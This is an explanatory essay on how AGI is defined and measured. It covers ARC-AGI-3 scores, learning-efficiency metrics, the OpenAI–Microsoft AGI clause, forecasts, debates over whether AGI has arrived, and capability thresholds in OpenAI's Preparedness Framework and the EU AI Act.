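Neither harness contains strategies for the games, unlike some that researchers have built. A harness made at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, because scores achieved with them partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote them.

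### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On the games, Astra met the efficiency requirement. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

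The definition also refers to "any skill", but the games cover few skills. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. At launch, ARC Prize had said that a top score would not prove AGI.

This is consistent, but it makes the test one-sided. If the harness is fair, a low score can show that a system learns less efficiently than people, but a high score can't show that it matches them on things the test doesn't cover. The foundation plans to keep releasing harder tests as long as it can find a gap between AI and people, so its verdict on AGI will depend partly on how thoroughly it searches for one.

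### The faster learner depends on the threshold

Two learners may have no definite ranking in ability to learn, even on a single task. Suppose learners A and B practise the same task, and a tester records how many examples each needs to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy required | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 examples | 50 examples |
| 90% | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |

A reaches 80% accuracy five times faster than B, but B reaches 90% ten times faster than A. Averaging the two results doesn't settle which learns faster, because the answer depends on what is averaged. B needs fewer examples on average, 75 against 505. But if the tester averages accuracy gained per example, A scores higher, because reaching 80% after 10 examples is a gain of 8 points per example, far more than any other result in the table.

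Chollet foresaw this and says that a comparison must fix the required level of skill in advance, which gives a clear answer for a particular purpose. A hospital that will see only ten cases of a rare disease should prefer A if 80% is good enough, while a factory with thousands of parts to inspect should prefer B. But fixing the level does not give a ranking that holds for every purpose, and neither would speed of adaptation, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to use to judge SAI. A tester can ignore the choice of threshold only when one learner is ahead at every threshold.

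ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of the problem because a player either completes a level or does not. But the foundation still has to weigh efficiency against completion. It divides the human reference's action count by the system's on each level and squares the result. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes only the first four, as efficiently as the human reference, scores 67%. One that finishes all five but takes 30% more actions than the reference on each scores 59%. Without the squaring, the second system would score 77% and rank above the first.

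### Which tasks should count?

The foundation sent a game back to its designer if fewer than two of the ten testers could finish it. It also built every game on ideas about space, objects and goals that people acquire early. These choices make sense for testing whether machines can match people, but they exclude anything that machines might learn more easily than people do. So the games cannot test Yann LeCun's claim that humans would fall far behind on problems whose structure has nothing to do with space or objects.

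These tests also leave out most of what people learn at work. A system that quickly learns the rules of a maze may be slow to learn how to calm an angry customer. A developer could choose tasks closer to the intended job, but the test would measure how well the system learns that job rather than how well it learns in general.

### How much did the system already know?

Chollet's formula requires a tester to measure prior knowledge, which is very hard to do for a model trained on much of the internet. Only relevant knowledge counts, so the recipes a model has read should not lower its score on a maze. But nobody can say exactly which parts of its training were relevant.

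Keeping tasks private does not solve the problem if they resemble public ones. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, while solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, referred to the numbers in the grid by ARC's colours for them, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the colours. This suggests that its training included a lot of ARC data. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, leaving it much less to learn during the test.

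Developers may be able to prepare models for ARC-AGI-3 in a similar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

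People also start with prior knowledge. The testers were adults, and some had presumably played many video games. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, but an adult and a language model will never closely meet that condition.

### What should computation cost?

Counting only actions favours systems that think a lot before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned more efficiently than the testers by number of actions, but it cost roughly 20 to 27 times as much per game.

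The choice of resource can therefore reverse the ranking. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity, which would make the human advantage enormous. That comparison is unfair to Astra, because its price also covers chips, buildings and the company's profit. Prices also change quickly, and a developer could make its model a more efficient learner, as measured by price, just by charging less. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost instead of combining them, so readers can decide how much each matters.

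### Learning that lasts

How a system learns matters most when it stays in one job and has to improve with practice. An employee who learns how a client likes reports written should remember it next month. Language models do not automatically retain what they learn while in use.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a short version of this ability, since players must use what they learned in the early levels to finish the later ones. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it devised for each game, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. But under the Standard harness, the notes last only for the current game. The scores do not measure whether playing one game helps with the next, or whether a model would remember either game a week later. Chollet's 2019 formula also leaves this out. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that a system starts each task with nothing it learned from earlier ones,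 though he says the formula could be extended.

Changing the model's parameters would make learning last longer, but new learning can overwrite old. In 2025 a group at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on those notes. Its accuracy in answering questions about the passage without the text rose from about 33% to 47%. But when the group trained it on a series of passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

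Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting the same year. After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small parts of its memory most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. Most of this forgetting was therefore avoidable, at least for simple facts.

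A measure of lasting learning needs at least two numbers, one for what a system gains and one for what it loses. Suppose an office has 100 old procedures and introduces 100 new ones. One system learns 90 of the new procedures but forgets 30 of the old, and another learns 60 but forgets none. Both end up knowing 160 procedures, but the first is more useful if the new ones come up more often, and the second is more useful if the old ones do.

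An employer could test how well a system learns at work by giving it a series of related jobs over several weeks and giving the same jobs to a copy whose memory is wiped after each one. If the first system needs less and less help and the copy does not, the difference shows how much the first has learned. Repeating one of the earliest jobs at the end would show how much it had forgotten.

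## What happens when AGI is used as a yes-or-no milestone?

Systems can score higher or lower on breadth and learning, but people who write contracts, make forecasts or announce breakthroughs often treat AGI as a milestone that a system either has or hasn't reached. OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to AGI for nearly seven years, then replaced that condition with fixed dates. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters define it differently, and experts who look at the same models disagree about whether it is already here. For many decisions, a threshold for one specific ability works better than a threshold for AGI.

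### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition treats generality as the ability to do many tasks, but counts only tasks that people pay for. The charter doesn't explain how to count "most".

Whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on how work is counted. Imagine an economy with 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 each, 25 clerks who earn $40,000 and 15 lawyers who earn $100,000. A system that outperforms the clerks and lawyers covers two of the three occupations and 68% of wages, but only 40% of workers. It is AGI by the first two counts but not by the third.

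Choosing "economically valuable" work as the standard is also a value judgement, as Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, a daughter's unpaid care for her father might not count, even though a nurse's care for a patient would.

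Using this definition, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". So OpenAI would have to forecast a milestone it had defined only loosely.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces how the clause's wording changed after that. At first only OpenAI, which stood to gain from triggering the clause, could do so, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*.

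In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

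A profit test is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", although the two companies could still have argued about what a system was *able* to earn. But profit is a poor measure of generality. A program that only chose advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do every office job might earn much less if rivals offered the same thing cheaply.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Several things depended on the verdict:

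- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, though it would keep some rights to models and products until 2032 in any case.

The panel would decide, but the announcement did not include the standard its members would apply. They would have been under a lot of pressure. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year, each year they delayed the verdict would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

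One provision of the new terms already relied on computing power, which is easier to measure than AGI because the companies don't have to agree on what intelligence is. Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing power thresholds.

The announcement of the latest version, from April 2026, does not mention AGI. OpenAI (2026) says it will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel has also been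 removed, along with any formal duty to announce AGI.

The change does not prove that the clause was unworkable, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. For example, OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud service. But the change did remove the risk of a dispute for both companies, since the end of 2030 is a fixed date. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had been reached, nothing in the published terms depended on it.

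OpenAI's official mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its chief executive restated that mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the day before the company announced the new terms, without defining AGI. Information Age reports that he has since called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". A vague goal causes fewer problems in a mission than in a contract, because no payment falls due when the company reaches it.

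### How the definition moves the forecast

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each has its own list of tests, all of which a single system must pass. In July 2026, the forecast dates for the two questions were four years apart. About 1,800 people had made forecasts on the first question and 1,900 on the second.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
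|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% at working out what pronouns refer to | Average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
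| Games or physical skill | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |
| Forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Parts of the first list are easy for the models of 2026, but the SAT test requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams during training. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, so its developer might have to train a new one to qualify. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether any developer chooses to do that. The second list requires a robot, or at least a system that can control one, and robotics has lagged behind work with text.

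The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a much more demanding definition in 2026. Under that definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it arrives by then, gave 2050 as the date. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so these experts think it becomes more likely than not only after that year.

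Requiring AI to surpass professionals in every such occupation delays the date considerably. If AI had a 99% chance of surpassing them in each of 100 occupations by a given year, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 37% chance of surpassing them in all 100. The real figure would be higher because progress in one occupation usually helps in others, but adding an occupation to the list can only delay the date or leave it unchanged.

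The definitions do not explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050, because different people answered the questions. The two Metaculus forecasts are a fairer comparison, since both come from users of the same site. Individual predictions vary even more. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. That is earlier than the Metaculus date for AI that is only weakly general.

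These differences would affect the promise in OpenAI's charter. Suppose OpenAI trusted Metaculus's forecasts and was sure which rival would reach AGI first. If the promise took effect two years before the forecast date, OpenAI would have had to start helping that rival in August 2026 under the first definition, but not until October 2030 under the second. It is hard to hold OpenAI to the promise when the start date can move by four years depending on the definition.

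### The claim that AGI is already here

In a 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are already AGI. Erika Johnson describes their case in an article for the university. They look for breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each. They then consider three tiers of evidence:

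1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test.
2. Gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and his colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers. In a 2025 Turing test at their university, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. They don't require the third tier for general intelligence, because hardly any humans reach it and we don't conclude that the rest lack general intelligence.

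They use the same comparison with humans to answer other objections. They answer the objection that language models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that the models have no body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking could barely move his and was plainly intelligent. Chen summarises the conclusion as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

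Here generality means the range of tasks a system can do now, judged against an individual person. The case is strong by that standard but much weaker if "general" means the ability to keep learning. The Hawking example doesn't support the claim in that sense, because Hawking kept learning physics for decades after he lost the use of his hands, whereas a language model does not automatically retain what it learns in use. The claim also doesn't establish AGI by OpenAI's definition, since a model can match individuals in many domains without outperforming people at most paid work.

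Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility, because developers train models on the benchmarks or on similar data. They want to see models perform reliably in unfamiliar situations and apply what they learned in one field to another. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently even when told of the uncertainty.

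That difference would matter to anyone who relied on the model's advice. Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but firms may be slow to use a capable system. Chen and his colleagues had also already argued that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it.

Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also accuse their opponents of weakening the original meaning of AGI, but the history of the term does not support this accusation. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was about the work that machines could do in industry and war. Quattrociocchi's group cites Legg and Hutter's measure as a standard that current systems fail to meet, but the measure is a scale with no threshold for passing.

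In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models only by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour well enough without intelligence. Showing that a system had AGI would require evidence of behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

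Vannacci's test is too strict because engineers will always know something about the mechanism of a machine they built, so a machine could fail the test however well it performed. We also can't work out whether a model can prove a particular theorem from knowing that it predicts tokens, any more than we can work out whether a person can from knowing that nerve cells fire. Bergen says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

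Vannacci asks whether the models are intelligent at all, not how general they are. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises a similar issue by tracing the Nature argument to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do rather than by what they are made of. Employers can judge which tasks a system can do without settling this issue, but anyone who wants to know whether it thinks has to settle it.

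The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to treating AGI as a yes-or-no question. It describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The other verdicts support this view.

| | What would count as AGI | Is it here? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and his colleagues | Strong performance in many domains, compared with individual people | Yes |
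| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Reliable performance and transfer in unfamiliar situations | No |
| Vannacci | Behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain | Nobody has shown it |
| Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney | A match for all human cognitive abilities | Very unlikely |

In response to the claims about GPT-6 Astra, Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He may well be right, but failing at one such task would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything, which Chen and his colleagues do not make.

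Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived must also specify which system qualifies. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The result is evidence about OpenAI's research, but not about what Astra could have done by itself.

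People now have the same dispute about superintelligence. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, in collaboration with Claude. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" if cars still could not drive themselves everywhere. Musk judged AI by its best result and LeCun by one of its worst, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived.

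### The case for dropping the milestone

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for the whole field, even with a better definition. They describe six "traps" and say that talk of AGI makes them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume that they share a goal |
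| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals produce claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A choice about what society should want looks like a technical one |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers adopt |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalised exclusion | The people and disciplines affected have no say in the goals |

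Generality debt, the least familiar of these, comes from putting off decisions about what a system is for. A hospital might buy a general assistant without deciding whether it should summarise notes or suggest treatments. Nobody would then know which tests it had to pass, and the hospital would have to make that decision later, perhaps after a mistake.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. One of its examples is the reported test of $100 billion in profit. The paper questions whether a profit-based goal would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities, and notes that the test is far from OpenAI's public definition of AGI.

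The evidence that these traps exist is stronger than the evidence that pursuing AGI causes them. Researchers also chase benchmark scores and leave out affected communities in work that has nothing to do with AGI, such as face recognition. Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues support their claim with arguments and examples, but they do not compare groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that don't. They suggest that if the field needs a single goal, it should be to support and benefit people. That is a better goal than a high benchmark score, but testing whether the field has achieved it is even harder than testing for AGI.

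Their recommendation to be specific does not depend on any of this. If a team promises to halve the errors in a hospital's discharge letters, everyone knows how to check whether it succeeded.

### The case for keeping it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the opposing view that AGI needs a better definition rather than a replacement. Their main example is Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI, which is modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. That scale lets regulators attach particular risks and rules to each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid some of the traps. But they reply that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it offers a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and that the word is now so hyped that careful definitions cannot fix the problem.

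The hype around AGI is a good reason to avoid the term in an advertisement, but a weaker reason for forecasters to give it up. Each Metaculus question keeps the same list of tests, so anyone can see how expectations have changed from year to year, even if they would have chosen other tests. If each forecaster used a private list of goals, nobody could compare their forecasts.

An arbitrary threshold can be useful if it is easy to check. Turning eighteen doesn't suddenly make people wise enough to vote, but a date of birth is easy to verify. AGI could work similarly if people agreed in advance on the tests and on who would run them. AGI Society mentions an attempt by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Other people would choose other tasks, but this claim could at least turn out to be false.

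A broad milestone also has an advantage over a list of specific dangers, because the list may leave something out. A government could review all its policies when an AI passes a published test for AGI. Getting the date of AGI's arrival wrong by a year or two would matter less for a review than for a contract worth billions.

### Thresholds for particular decisions

Most decisions about an AI system depend on only a few of its abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself.

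A model counts as High for cyberattacks if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit the kinds of flaw that matter in real attacks. One way to count as Critical is to be able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could do damage before they are released.

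OpenAI can apply these thresholds without deciding whether a model is AGI. A model that could find unknown flaws in many well-defended power grids and write working attacks on them without human help would be Critical even if it could not remember yesterday's conversation or control a robot arm. A model with a wide range of harmless skills might not reach High in any area. The thresholds still leave room for argument. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, which again raises the problem of choosing a human to compare it with. OpenAI also writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and can change the rules.

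The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a threshold that outsiders can check more easily. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

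A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the threshold. Doubling the text would take it to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above.

Computing power is a crude stand-in for danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. To allow for this, the law lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets a developer above it argue that its model does not pose such risks. The law defines a "general-purpose" model by the range of tasks it can do competently, and does not require the model to match a human.

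A newer proposal would need thresholds of this kind to work. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. If the steps were levels of general intelligence, the companies would first have to agree on a scale for measuring it, but if they were specific abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers, a tester could check each one separately. The companies could then agree on safeguards without agreeing on whether AGI had arrived.
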